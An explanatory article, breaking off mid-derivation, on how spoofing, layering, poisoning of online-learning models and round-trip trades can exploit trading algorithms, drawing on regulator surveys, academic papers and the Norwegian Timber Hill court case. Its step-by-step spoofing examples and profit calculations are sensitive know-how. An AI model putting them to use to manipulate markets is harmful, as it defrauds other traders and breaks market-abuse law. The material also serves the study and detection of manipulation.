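# How order flow can manipulate trading algorithms that learn from market data

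## What do trading algorithms learn from the order book, and how often are they updated?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial assets by computer programs that choose the timing, price or size of orders without a person approving each one. Many of these programs forecast prices over the next second or minute, largely from the market's record of orders to buy and sell. Any trader can add to that record, honestly or not, so a manipulator can post orders that distort the current forecast. If the program also updates itself as data arrive, the manipulator can teach it a false pattern. How much this second method matters in practice depends on how often trading firms update their models, and there is surprisingly little public evidence on that.

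### The order book

For each asset, an exchange keeps an order book, the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders by price and size. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price yet. The sender can cancel it any time before it trades. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best-priced orders in the book. Orders, cancellations and trades make up the order flow.

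Here is a small invented book for one share, with prices in euros:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | 100.02 | 300 |
| Sell | 100.01 | 200 |
| Buy | 100.00 | 400 |
| Buy | 99.99 | 500 |
| Buy | 99.98 | 600 |

The highest buy order is at 100.00 and the lowest sell order is at 100.01, so the midprice, halfway between them, is 100.005. A trader who sends a market order to buy 300 shares gets 200 at 100.01 and 100 at 100.02. The lowest remaining sell order is then at 100.02, so the midprice has risen by half a cent to 100.01, and this rise is the order's price impact.

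Imbalance is the book's buy volume minus its sell volume, divided by their sum. It runs from -1 (only sellers) to 1 (only buyers). The book in the table holds 1,500 shares to buy and 1,000 to sell, so its imbalance is 500 / 2,500 = 0.2. Some traders count only the shares at the best price on each side, which here gives (400 - 200) / 600, or about 0.33. A positive imbalance tends to come before a price rise, partly because the side with fewer shares runs out first. In this book, once the 200 shares at 100.01 are gone, the price has to move up.

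Suppose a trader adds a limit order to the book in the table, to buy another 1,000 shares at 99.98. No shares trade and the best prices don't change, but the imbalance of the whole book rises from 0.2 to 0.43. If the trader cancels the order a moment later, the imbalance returns to 0.2.

### From a forecast to an order

Market makers are among the heaviest users of such numbers. These traders continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker who expects the price to rise will want to raise both offers before others buy at the old price. Other programs carry out trades for investors who have already decided what to buy. The Dutch market regulator, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), calls these execution algorithms in its 2023 study *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, and reserves "trading algorithm" for programs that make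 the investment decision themselves. A typical execution algorithm splits a pension fund's large order into small pieces to avoid pushing the price against the fund. It too can use a forecast, for instance to buy sooner when the price looks likely to rise.

The AFM's simplest example of a trading algorithm has a single rule: if the price will be higher one second from now, send a buy order. Experienced traders might write the rule for predicting the price by hand ("the price rose more than 1 per cent in the last ten seconds, so assume it keeps rising"). Or the firm might use supervised learning, which means fitting a model to many past examples with known outcomes. The model's inputs are called features, and the parameters that set how much each feature counts are called weights.

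A toy version with a single feature shows the arithmetic. Let I be the imbalance and w its weight, and let the model put the probability of a price rise in the next second at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-wI)).

This is a logistic regression, one of the model types that the AFM found in use. Suppose training on past data gave w = 2 and the firm buys whenever p exceeds 0.65 (both numbers are made up). With the book as in the table, I = 0.2 and p is about 0.60, so the program does nothing. When the order for an extra 1,000 shares appears at 99.98, I rises to 0.43 and p to about 0.70, so the program buys, even though that order has not traded and may never trade.

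In both versions of that rule, a programmer decided in advance what the program does after the forecast. The AFM calls such programs implicitly machine-learning based. In explicitly machine-learning based programs, the model itself picks the action. Such models are usually trained with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The program tries an action in some state of the market, records how much the action eventually added to a goal such as profit, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that did well. For example, if cancelling an order in a certain kind of book tended to end in high profits, the program becomes more likely to cancel when it encounters a similar book.

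### Three ways of responding to recent data

"The algorithm adapts to the market" can mean at least three different things, and much of the imprecision in discussions of learning algorithms comes from confusing them.

In the weakest sense, only the inputs change. A frozen model keeps the same relationship between book and forecast, here w = 2, for as long as the firm uses it. It still recomputes I, and with it p, whenever the book changes, so any order that someone posts or cancels can change the forecast. The toy program has behaved as a frozen model so far.

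A frozen model can still respond to past orders, because firms feed it features such as the average imbalance over the last second or the price trend over the last minute. An order cancelled thirty seconds ago may still affect the one-minute trend. Once the longest window has passed, the order no longer affects the model.

The firm refits the weights of a periodically retrained model on recent data, perhaps every night or every month, and then trades with the new version. Between refits, the model behaves exactly like a frozen one.

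An online learner revises its weights after each new observation or small batch. For the toy model the standard revision is

new w = old w + s(y - p)I,

where y is 1 if the price did rise and 0 if it did not, and s is a step size that the firm chooses. Take s = 0.5 and the inflated book with I = 0.43 and p = 0.70. If the price then fails to rise, the weight drops by 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.15, from 2 to 1.85. From then on the program treats every imbalance, including honest ones, as slightly weaker evidence of a rise. The boundary with periodic retraining is a matter of degree, since a firm that refits every few seconds on the last few minutes of data has something close to an online learner under another name.

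Reinforcement learning can produce either a frozen model or an online learner. A firm can train a program by trial and error in a simulated market, then fix its parameters before deploying it. The program is an online learner only if the trial and error continues in the live market. Models trained by other methods can also learn online. For example, the toy model above uses plain supervised learning and updates after every observation.

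### Input attacks and poisoning attacks

This distinction determines what a manipulator can achieve. An input attack, which machine-learning researchers also call evasion, distorts a model's output through its current input data without changing its parameters. The order for 1,000 shares at 99.98 would be an input attack if the trader posted it only to raise p and trigger the program's purchase. The most familiar real-world form is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by posting orders they intend to cancel. Input attacks work on both frozen models and online learners, and their effect ends soon after the false data leave the inputs.

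A poisoning attack supplies data that change the parameters to the attacker's advantage. A manipulator could poison the toy online learner by repeatedly producing a buy-heavy book with I = 0.43, followed by a price that does not rise. With the numbers above, sixteen such observations in a row turn the weight negative. The program then leans towards selling when buyers outnumber sellers, and it continues to do so after the manipulator has stopped, until new data correct it. An actual model would take far more than sixteen, because a real market would supply many genuine observations in between. The same sixteen observations would never affect a truly frozen model, and they would affect a periodically retrained model only from the next refit, when they would count alongside everything else in the training window.

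The AFM's exploratory report *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) makes the same distinction by timing. Attackers can tamper with the data or labels used in training, or they can feed manipulated signals into a model's live inputs. The AFM discusses both as poisoned data, a common usage that hides the difference. For an online learner, training and use overlap, so a deceptive order can distort the current forecast and then, a second later, serve as a training example.

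### What firms are known to run

The most detailed public study of working trading algorithms is still the one carried out in 2022 by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. It surveyed a sample of Dutch proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, and then interviewed their specialists. According to its summary, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, the sample consisted of four major firms. Between 80 and 100 per cent of their algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. The share was lower for options, though firms there used machine learning extensively to set quantities such as volatility that feed into trading.

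Almost all the models used supervised learning to predict a price, with methods ranging from linear and logistic regression to neural networks. Programmers had hard-coded the rules for sending, amending or cancelling orders in response to a prediction. The toy model therefore has the right structure, but it is much smaller than the real ones, which had hundreds of features and sometimes thousands. Many of these were variations on the quantity in the book, the price trend, volatility and imbalance. For example, one model might use the imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds as three separate features. The most recent data predicted best, and no model relied on fundamental analysis, the study of what a company is worth.

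The AFM inferred a weakness from this design. If the order book drives the forecast and the forecast triggers orders, a deliberate disturbance of the book directly affects trading. Firms that use similar data and features may also be able to guess how a rival's model will respond, and so influence it. If a model uses imbalance in ten different combinations, the firm running it may take longer to notice that somebody is exploiting it. The reasoning seems sound, but the study did not measure how easily anyone could manipulate the models. It examined how they work inside and expressly excluded their interactions with other traders.

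The AFM found that firms changed the weights "regularly", which could change a model's behaviour, so these firms do not train a model once and then leave it alone. The AFM did not give an interval. "Regularly" could mean every month, every night or every few minutes, and the difference would matter greatly to someone trying to poison the model. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use, although most of the firms thought it might become a promising technique.

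These findings don't generalise very far. The firms mostly ran market-making and arbitrage strategies (arbitrage exploits price differences between related assets or venues) over extremely short horizons, and the AFM warned that its findings do not represent even high-frequency trading as a whole, let alone slower funds. The study relied on firms' own reports and describes their practices in 2022, and machine learning has changed a great deal since then.

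Practice may well have changed in four years, but the AFM's 2026 report is poor evidence that it has, because the AFM did not survey firms' models again. The report describes a move from static rules to adaptive systems that "learn in real-time", which taken literally would mean that online learners are now normal. The only evidence the AFM names in that passage is its own 2023 study, which found supervised models with regularly updated weights, a weaker finding than real-time learning. Later in the report, the AFM writes that market makers and proprietary traders use self-learning models to forecast short-term prices and order flow, again without data on how many do so or how the models update. Its annex defines a self-learning model as one that continuously refines itself by taking actions and learning from feedback. That is close to a definition of reinforcement learning in live use, which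 the AFM had looked for in its 2023 study and not found.

Two months earlier, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body led by market participants, came close to the opposite conclusion. Its report *AI in Trading* (2026) draws on discussions with practitioners among the board's members, who most often described AI as an input to a larger system, supplying price forecasts or liquidity estimates to conventional code that does the trading. The board concluded that more autonomous and adaptive arrangements are "not currently observed in market-facing applications".

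FMSB's illustrative case studies make that less conclusive. In one, a currency dealer refines all its forecasting and risk models on live market data, while reinforcement learning adjusts the prices it shows to clients. In another, two corporate bond dealers run reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning from their own trades. These are scenarios for thinking about risk, not reports of what any firm does. Still, FMSB asks that the currency dealer's models go through the same checks as "any other model updating in real-time", which suggests that its members didn't consider such updating unusual. FMSB also left long-established methods such as ordinary linear regression out of its scope. It therefore would not have counted a linear forecast refitted every few seconds as AI, even though such a forecast learns online and could be poisoned.

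Broader surveys have a similar but worse problem. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, and some national authorities questioned firms in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI across 728 responses. Ten of those uses concerned algorithmic trading and three concerned high-frequency trading. The gap between these results and the AFM's 80 to 100 per cent probably comes mostly from who answered. A third of the respondents had ten or fewer staff. Portugal and Malta together supplied 319 responses, while the Netherlands, home to the firms in the AFM's study, supplied eight. Wording may account for some of the remaining gap. The AFM had noticed that a firm may answer no when asked whether it uses machine learning in trading, then yes when asked whether its algorithms use the output of a machine-learning model anywhere.

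The same gap appeared in two parallel surveys by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, which published the results for consultation in March 2025. Of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies, 63 per cent said that firms in their markets were using AI in algorithmic trading or might soon do so. Of 184 market organisations and firms, under 8 per cent reported such use themselves. Some of the regulators said that complex models take time to compute and so may not suit trading that depends on speed. This limits forecasting more than learning, because a firm can calculate new weights on a separate machine and swap them in when they are ready.

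The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published the most recent survey, the fourth in their series, on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 responding firms used AI, with the caution that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. Only 2 per cent had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But a model can update often with almost no autonomy. For example, a manipulator could still poison a price model that refits itself every minute and passes a number to hard-coded trading rules.

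None of these figures gives the interval between updates, perhaps partly because nobody has settled what counts as an update. In 2023 the AFM raised as an open question whether a model is still the same algorithm after a firm retrains it or adds a feature. Firms in its jurisdiction must tell the supervisor which algorithm carried out each trade, so a model retrained a hundred times under the same label would look unchanged in those records. In a February 2026 briefing, summarised by the law firm Linklaters, ESMA warned that a series of small changes can add up to a material one that the firm never tested.

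## How do spoofing and layering steer an algorithm that reads the order book?

To sell at a higher price, a spoofer posts large buy orders, waits for other traders to react, sells to them and then cancels the buy orders. This is an input attack: it manipulates the data an algorithm reads, so it also works on models that have stopped learning. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Spoofing and its Regulation* (2022), each of these steps is acceptable on its own, and healthy markets depend on all of them. Together they mislead other traders because the large orders are anonymous, and those traders assume that whoever placed them has new information.

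### One spoof, step by step

This example uses the order book and the toy model from the previous section. The book holds 1,500 shares to buy and 1,000 to sell, with best prices of 100.00 and 100.01. The program buys when it estimates the probability of a price rise at more than 0.65. A trader wants to sell 300 shares. The trader could sell immediately at 100.00 per share, but is willing to spoof to get 100.01.

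1. The spoofer posts the genuine order, to sell 300 shares at 100.01. It queues behind 200 shares that a market maker already offers at that price. The imbalance drops from 0.2 to 200 / 2,800 = 0.07.
2. The spoofer posts the misleading order, to buy 2,000 shares at 99.98. The book now holds 3,500 shares to buy and 1,300 to sell, so the imbalance jumps to 2,200 / 4,800 = 0.46. The forecast probability of a rise goes from 0.54 to 0.71.
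3. The market maker, who uses a similar forecast, no longer wants to sell at 100.01. It cancels its 200 shares and offers them at 100.02 instead, which leaves the spoofer's 300 shares first in line.
4. The toy program sends a market order to buy 300 shares and gets the spoofer's, at 100.01.
5. The spoofer cancels the order for 2,000 shares. The imbalance is 0.2 again and the forecast is back to 0.60.

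Ignoring fees, the spoofer has gained 300 × €0.01 = €3 compared with selling immediately. The program owns 300 shares that it would not buy given its current forecast, and it loses €3 if it sells them at €100.00.

The spoofer's main risk is that the misleading order will be filled. At 99.98, it sits behind genuine buy orders for 1,500 shares: 400 at 100.00, 500 at 99.99 and the 600 already waiting at 99.98. Suppose that before step 4 a pension fund sells 3,500 shares with one market order. The spoofer, who wanted to sell, has bought 2,000 shares at 99.98. If the best remaining buy order is at 99.95, selling them at that price loses 2,000 × €0.03 = €60. The original 300 shares have also lost 5 cents each, another €15. The total loss of €75 is 25 times the gain from a successful spoof.

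Let s be the chance that the spoof works and q the chance that the misleading order executes first. If neither happens, the spoofer cancels and sells at 100.00 as before, so the expected gain is 3s - 75q. If the spoof works 60 per cent of the time, it is profitable on average only when q is below 2.4 per cent.

Actual success rates may be much lower. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, searched for spoofs in 127 Canadian stocks between May 2010 and July 2011, with data that tracked each anonymised trader. They found 128 attempted spoofing orders per stock per day, of which 5 succeeded, meaning that the genuine order on the other side traded. At that 4 per cent success rate, the spoofer in the example could tolerate a fill risk of only 0.16 per cent. The study can't measure the fill risk spoofers face, because it included only orders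 that the trader eventually cancelled.

### What layering changes

A layering trader would split the 2,000 shares, for instance into 700 at 99.99, 700 at 99.98 and 600 at 99.97. The toy model adds up all the shares in the book, so the imbalance is still 0.46. But other models give some prices more weight than others, and orders at several prices are likely to affect whichever prices the victim's model counts. Splitting the false volume also avoids placing one conspicuous order.

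Layering does not always reduce the risk that the spoofer's orders will be filled. The nearest layer, at 99.99, has only 900 honest shares ahead of it. A market order to sell 1,600 shares would fill 700 of the layered shares, but only 100 shares of the single order at 99.98. To lower that risk, a spoofer has to place the layers further from the best bid, where they may also affect forecasts less.

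### How much should a spoofer spoof?

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, treat spoofing as an optimisation problem. The trader in their model has five minutes to sell 30 lots of shares and can use limit orders, market orders and misleading buy orders at the best price.

They begin with Nasdaq data from October 2017. They compute imbalance from the best prices only and call the book buy-heavy when it exceeds 1/3, which means that the best buy price holds more than twice as many shares as the best sell price. Below -1/3 the book is sell-heavy, and in between it is neutral. These are their estimates for Intel, in events per second:

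| State of the book | Market orders to buy | Market orders to sell | Midprice rises | Midprice falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-heavy | 0.270 | 0.040 | 0.199 | 0.096 |
| Neutral | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Sell-heavy | 0.047 | 0.312 | 0.096 | 0.199 |

Market buy orders arrive about five times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a neutral one. The midprice moves one cent at a time, so in a buy-heavy book it drifts up by about a tenth of a cent per second. But for Amazon, Baidu and Google, market buy orders were most frequent when the book was sell-heavy.

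The crucial assumption is that a book made buy-heavy by spoofing has the same effects as one made buy-heavy by genuine orders. The spoofer needs a lot of shares to create such a book, roughly 10,000 at the best buy price to turn Intel's typical sell-heavy book into a buy-heavy one.

The trader chooses when to spoof and when to send market orders so as to maximise the expected value of

cash + value of unsold shares - a × (inventory², summed over time) - f × (seconds spent spoofing).

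The third term penalises holding many shares for long. The last term is the expected fine, which Cartea and colleagues model as a constant charge f for every second of spoofing. Spoofing pays at a given moment if its benefits exceed f. These benefits are the upward drift on the unsold shares, the faster sale of the genuine orders, and the trader's gain or loss when a misleading order executes. The trader therefore stops once few shares are left, and never spoofs a book that is already buy-heavy.

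In 10,000 simulated sales without spoofing, the trader sold on average 24 of the 30 lots with market orders and 6 with limit orders. With spoofing and no fine, it sold 15 lots with market orders and 24 with limit orders. The total exceeds 30 because between 9 and 10 lots of misleading orders also executed, and the trader had to resell them. At 300 shares per lot, spoofing raised the proceeds of selling the original 9,000 shares by $3,639. The trader spoofed less when the expected fine was about $8 per second of spoofing, and stopped entirely at about $12.

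Cartea and colleagues name two sources of profit. First, the trader pays less in market-order costs and earns the difference between the best bid and ask whenever it uses limit orders to resell shares it bought accidentally. Second, it sells at higher prices because the midprice drifts up. Going by the fees and the numbers of executed orders in the paper, the savings on trading costs account for about $80 of the $3,639, and nearly all the rest comes from the drift.

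The drift is also the least believable part of the model. The estimated rates of change imply that Intel's book stayed buy-heavy for only 1.2 seconds on average. The drift was measured over these short spells, but the simulation lets the spoofer sustain it for five minutes without anyone growing suspicious. The simulated midprice ends 52 cents higher than without spoofing, although the rates in the table would produce a difference of only about 31 cents in 300 seconds. The paper calls the case an extreme example. The direction of the effects seems right to the extent that other traders follow the imbalance, but the dollar amounts are a poor guide to what a spoofer could earn.

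### Which orders move a forecast most?

A more basic objection is that a spoofer has good reason to post misleading orders away from the best price, because orders at the best price execute first. Orders further away don't change the imbalance at the best prices, so they are useful only if other traders look deeper into the book.

Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, gave each price level its own weight in the order book imbalance and fitted the weights to ten stocks traded in Canada. The levels away from the best price generally mattered more for the next price change.

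Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated the effect of size and distance directly. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, on a million orders for bitcoin and ether against the dollar on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The network outputs a probability distribution for the change in the midprice over the next second.

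The network has 31 features. One is the gap between the best buy and sell prices, and the other 30 are running totals of recent orders. In these totals, a limit order of size v, posted t seconds ago at a distance of d basis points (hundredths of a per cent) from the midprice, counts for

v × e^(-βt) × e^(-ηd).

The number β sets how quickly an order's weight falls with age, and η sets how quickly it falls with distance. Three values of β and four of η, applied separately to buy and sell orders, give 24 totals. The other six totals cover orders that trade immediately, for which distance is irrelevant. Even at the slowest setting, an order loses almost two-thirds of its weight in a tenth of a second. The totals count new orders and ignore cancellations, so a misleading order still affects the forecast briefly after the spoofer cancels it.

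Fabre and Challet added imaginary orders to real moments in the data and recomputed the forecast to see which orders matter. Larger orders and those closer to the best price had more effect, with the greatest effect from orders of at least $50,000 within several basis points of that price. For bitcoin, large sell orders still had a statistically significant effect up to 10 basis points away. Imaginary bitcoin orders also shifted the forecast for ether, much more reliably than imaginary ether orders shifted the forecast for bitcoin. A spoofer could therefore post misleading orders in one market and trade in another.

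These results rest on only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, and nobody actually posted the orders. They show that the forecasts of this kind of model are easy to move, which matters for a program that trades on them. The results don't establish whether the market price would also move.

Fabre and Challet then tested whether each real order could have helped a hypothetical spoofer sell $100 of bitcoin at the best selling price. The spoofer's expected cost accounts for the chance that the genuine order trades, the chance that the misleading order executes and the spoofer has to sell what it bought, and a fee of 5 basis points for trades that execute immediately. They flagged a real order as suspicious if adding it lowered this expected cost.

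Of the 88 million orders posted between 4 and 7 December 2024, 8.6 million were worth at least $4,500, and the paper's model flagged about 31 per cent of those larger orders. The paper dates the training data to December 2022, so if both dates are correct, the model had not been retrained for two years.

The 31 per cent is the share of large orders that could have made a spoof profitable, whatever the trader intended. It is not an estimate of how much spoofing there is, and the data did not identify traders. The result also depends on the arbitrary $100 size of the genuine sell order. Avoiding the 5-basis-point fee on $100 saves 5 cents, while reselling an accidental purchase of $25,000, about the average size of a flagged large order, costs $12.50 in fees alone. So the method flags an order of that size only when its estimated chance of execution is tiny. More orders would have qualified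 if the genuine order had been larger.

Some of the flagged orders look suspicious for other reasons. They often came in bursts of similar, round sizes, and many bursts covered several prices, as in layering. But market makers also have legitimate reasons to post orders at several prices.

None of the large flagged orders was at the best price. Fabre and Challet take this as a sign that spoofers rarely post there, and as a problem for models like the one by Cartea and colleagues, in which the spoofer does. This inference is close to circular, because Fabre and Challet's method penalises orders that are likely to execute, so it would hardly ever flag one at the best price.

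Other studies' definitions also limit where they can find spoofs. Brogaard and colleagues counted a buy order as a possible spoof only if it beat the best existing buy price. In their example, the best buy price is $99 and the best sell price is $100, and a trader who wants to buy at $98.75 posts a large sell order between them so that others lower their prices. According to Cartea and colleagues, an earlier study of the Korea Exchange by Lee, Eom and Park counted only orders at least six price steps from the market. It therefore remains unclear where spoofers usually post.

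### Guessing how a rival's model will react

A spoofer needs some idea of how other programs respond to an order. A trading firm can get this from its own model, if the AFM is right that shared data and features make rivals' reactions guessable. Suppose the firm's model has learned that many new buy orders in the last few microseconds tend to precede a price rise. Its rivals' models have probably learned the same relationship, so the firm could post buy orders to push their forecasts slightly upwards. The modest network that Fabre and Challet trained is roughly the tool the firm would need, though the firm could not use it to find the threshold at which a particular rival starts to trade.

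The AFM also warned that a victim that uses imbalance in many combinations may be slow to notice the manipulation, and a small change to the toy model shows why. So far, the model's probability has depended on a score of 2I, where I is the imbalance. Suppose the score is 2I + 3IT, where T is 1 in a rising market, 0 in a flat one and -1 in a falling one. The spoof described above raised I by 0.39, which adds 1.9 to the new score in a rising market and 0.8 in a flat one, but subtracts 0.4 in a falling one. An analyst checking whether large buy orders lead to bad purchases would find a strong effect on some days, a weak one on others and sometimes the reverse. With hundreds of features, the pattern would be much harder to find.

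These two arguments are in tension because interactions that hide a spoof from the victim also make the victim's response harder to predict from outside. A spoofer with a good copy of the victim's model has the advantage, because it can calculate the response while the victim does not know there is anything to look for. With a poor copy, the spoofer may push the forecast the wrong way.

### When spoofing does not pay

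Tao and colleagues illustrate the basic trade-off in spoofing with a small example. A trader wants to buy two shares, and the book offers one share at each price from 10 upwards. Buying now costs 10 + 11 = 21. If the trader waits, all prices rise by 1 with probability u or else fall by 1, so the expected cost is 19 + 4u. In a balanced market u is 0.5, so waiting also costs 21 on average. Suppose the trader places a misleading sell order that lowers u to 0.4 but executes with probability q. If it executes, the trader has to buy the share back for 1 more than it sold for. The expected cost is then 20.6 + q, so the spoof saves money on average only if q is below 0.4.

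They also derive a general condition for a book with the same number of shares at every price. For a trader who wants to buy, and an imbalance I of zero or less, no misleading order at any single price level pays exactly when, at every level,

rmw(1 - I²) / 2 ≤ rQ + n.

Here r is the size of the purchase relative to the shares at one price, m is the expected price move, in price steps, when the imbalance is at its maximum of 1, and w is the weight of the level where the misleading order sits. Q is the probability that a market order reaches past that level and executes the misleading order, and n is the average number of steps by which market orders overshoot it, counting zero for those that don't. The left side is the benefit of the first misleading share and the right side its cost. (If I is positive, the condition still rules out spoofing, but spoofing may fail to pay even when the condition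 does not hold.)

Spoofing is profitable in this model only when the fill risk, Q, is very low. For example, if the book is balanced, its five price levels have equal weights, and the trader buys as much as the volume at one level, Q must be below about 2.3 per cent for BlackBerry, whose estimated m is 0.467. The limit is about 0.5 per cent for Bank of Montreal, whose price responded much less to imbalance (m = 0.103). Spoofing is also less attractive when the trader has little to buy, or when the book is already lopsided, because 1 - I² is then small.

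Suspicion lowers the gains further, though it may not eliminate them. In Williams and Skrzypacz (2021), in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, a market maker knows that some traders place an order, cancel it and then trade in the opposite direction. The market maker still adjusts the price after a cancelled order, because some of these orders were sincere and carried information. The more traders spoof, the smaller the adjustment, and if nobody cancelled for honest reasons, spoofing would earn nothing. (Simulated markets, discussed later, test similar ideas with traders who adapt.)

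The model also predicts that spoofing is most common in moderately liquid markets. If few traders have inside knowledge of the asset's value, the market maker barely reacts to orders, so a spoofer has little to exploit. If many do, a trader who switches from selling to buying looks suspicious, because informed traders don't normally change direction. Brogaard and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada, where spoofing was most common on days when a stock's prices were moderately efficient.

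Expected penalties appear to deter spoofing in practice as well. Brogaard and colleagues found that in the five days after the US Securities and Exchange Commission published legal action over market manipulation, spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that were also listed in the United States, compared with stocks listed only in Canada. Williams and Skrzypacz point out that high-frequency traders who constantly cancel orders for legitimate reasons make a spoofer's cancellations less suspicious, which makes spoofing more profitable.

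## How can real trades exploit a pricing rule that does not change?

A spoofer's large order is useful only while nobody trades with it. But if a program changes its prices after every trade according to a fixed rule, someone who knows the rule can move those prices with ordinary trades. Two Norwegian day traders did this for several months in 2007 and 2008. The theory of price impact shows which rules are vulnerable.

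### The Timber Hill case

Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the American firm Interactive Brokers, ran a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. The program was usually active all day, including in the thinly traded shares Odfjell B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Hafslund B. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), two day traders noticed that the program moved its buying and selling prices automatically after a trade, however few shares had changed hands. TradeWinds, a shipping news outlet, named the traders, who did not know each other, as Peder Veiby, a business student, and Svend Egil Larsen, a professional.

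Normally, when a trader buys 100 of 1,000 shares on offer, the other 900 stay on offer at the same price. Timber Hill's program cancelled the remainder and posted new orders at higher prices. Typically, a trader began with a fairly large purchase at the program's selling price before it had moved. The trader then bought a few shares at a time, and the program raised both its buying and selling prices after each purchase. Once its buying price was high enough, the trader sold everything back. If this took several sales, the program lowered its prices after each one, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The traders also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

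The court attributed the traders' success mainly to the programming, but they also benefited from having few other buyers and sellers to disturb the price and from finishing quickly, often within a few minutes. Kjøde (2010), the exchange's head of investigations, reported in *Robotsaken* that only three member firms took part in all the episodes, and that these firms accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the volume in most of them.

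Veiby made 243,000 kroner from the 42 episodes prosecutors charged him with, and Larsen made 156,442 kroner from his 30. They averaged about 5,500 kroner per episode before commission and sometimes lost money. Their trading repeatedly set off the exchange's automatic alarms. On 14 March 2008, prices in Odfjell B swung so much that the exchange halted trading in the share. Larsen told the Financial Times, in a report that AmCham Norway republished as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, that he had attracted attention by placing some larger trades.

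The public evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Timber Hill left the rule unchanged during these months. The dissenting Supreme Court judges reasoned that the method worked for so long because the program could not correct itself until someone responsible for it noticed the continual losses, whereas a human trader would soon have noticed them and stopped. The majority said that Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way, but gave no date. The firm could also have changed details, such as the size of each price change, without fixing the basic flaw.

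If the rule was fixed, this was an input attack, even though the program's prices depended on earlier trades.

### Why the court acquitted

An Oslo court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90, and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

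All five judges agreed that the trading met the statutory definition of market manipulation, even though every trade was real. The small purchases suggested an interest in the shares that the traders did not have, and the resulting prices were artificial. The majority still acquitted the traders, "under tvil" (with doubt). They relied on a general principle of Norwegian criminal law that exempts conduct covered by a statute's wording if legislators did not mean to punish it.

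Several facts persuaded the majority. Experts testified that people in the market widely accepted such trading. The men had acted openly, and they were small traders who could do little harm to the market. They had also usually bought less than the full amount on offer, which in the experts' view kept others from concluding that the price was too low. The majority added that a firm might sensibly run a program that others can sometimes exploit, if a better one would cost more than the losses.

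The dissenting judges objected that the men had exploited the flaw over many trades instead of reporting it, and had created false prices each time. They also pointed out that price swings in one of the shares had affected derivatives issued by the bank DnB NOR.

The acquittal is therefore weak support for the idea that traders may do anything they like to a machine. In *Robotsaken*, a talk given a month later, the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), stressed that the majority had been in doubt and had based its decision on the particular facts of the case. He also raised the possibility of making traders in future cases surrender their profits without a criminal conviction.

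### A toy version

Suppose a program sells a share at 100.0 kroner and buys it at 99.8. After each purchase by a trader it raises both prices by 0.1, and after each sale it lowers both by 0.1, whatever the number of shares. A trader makes ten purchases of 100 shares, at 100.0, 100.1 and so on up to 100.9. The average cost is 100.45, and the program now buys at 100.8. If it accepts all 1,000 shares in one trade, the trader earns

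1,000 × (100.8 - 100.45) = 350 kroner.

The trader raised the price with ten trades and needed only one, at the lower end of the spread, to sell the shares. Suppose instead that every 100 shares sold lowers the buying price by 0.1. The first 100 shares then sell at 100.8 and the last 100 at 99.9. The average sale price is 100.35, so the round trip loses 100 kroner.

The Norwegian traders did something more profitable than buying in equal pieces, because they bought a large block before driving up the price. In the toy market, a trader could buy 910 shares at 100.0 and then make nine purchases of 10 shares. The program's buying price again ends at 100.8, but the 1,000 shares cost only 100.045 on average. The table gives the profit in kroner under the original rule, depending on how many equal sales the trader needs:

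| Purchases | One sale | Five sales | Ten sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 100 shares | 350 | 150 | -100 |
| One of 910, nine of 10 | 755 | 555 | 305 |

Each additional sale costs the trader 50 kroner, so a program that offers to buy only a few shares at a time limits its losses. In this example, however, even ten sales are not enough to protect it from a trader who buys the large block first.

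### Which rules can a round trip exploit?

Huberman and Stanzl (2004) answered this question for a general market in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*. They define price manipulation as a round trip with positive expected profit, where a round trip is a series of trades that leaves the trader with no net change in shares. The trader has no information about the asset's value and knows only how prices respond to trades.

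They distinguish two effects of a trade of q shares, where q is negative for a sale. The permanent impact U(q) is the change in the price quoted for later trades. The immediate impact P(q) is the difference between the price quoted before the trade and the price the trader actually pays or receives. If these responses stay the same over time and the trader has enough opportunities to trade, ruling out profitable round trips requires

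U(q) = λq, with λ ≥ 0.

Permanent impact has to be linear. Trading twice as many shares must move the price twice as far, and a sale must lower the price as much as a purchase of the same size raises it.

To see why, suppose a block of q shares moves the price by less than q separate one-share trades would, so U(q) is less than qU(1). Sales and purchases of equal size still have equal effects. A trader can exploit the difference as follows:

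1. Buy one share at a time, mq times. The price rises by mqU(1) in total, so the average purchase costs about half that much more than the starting price.
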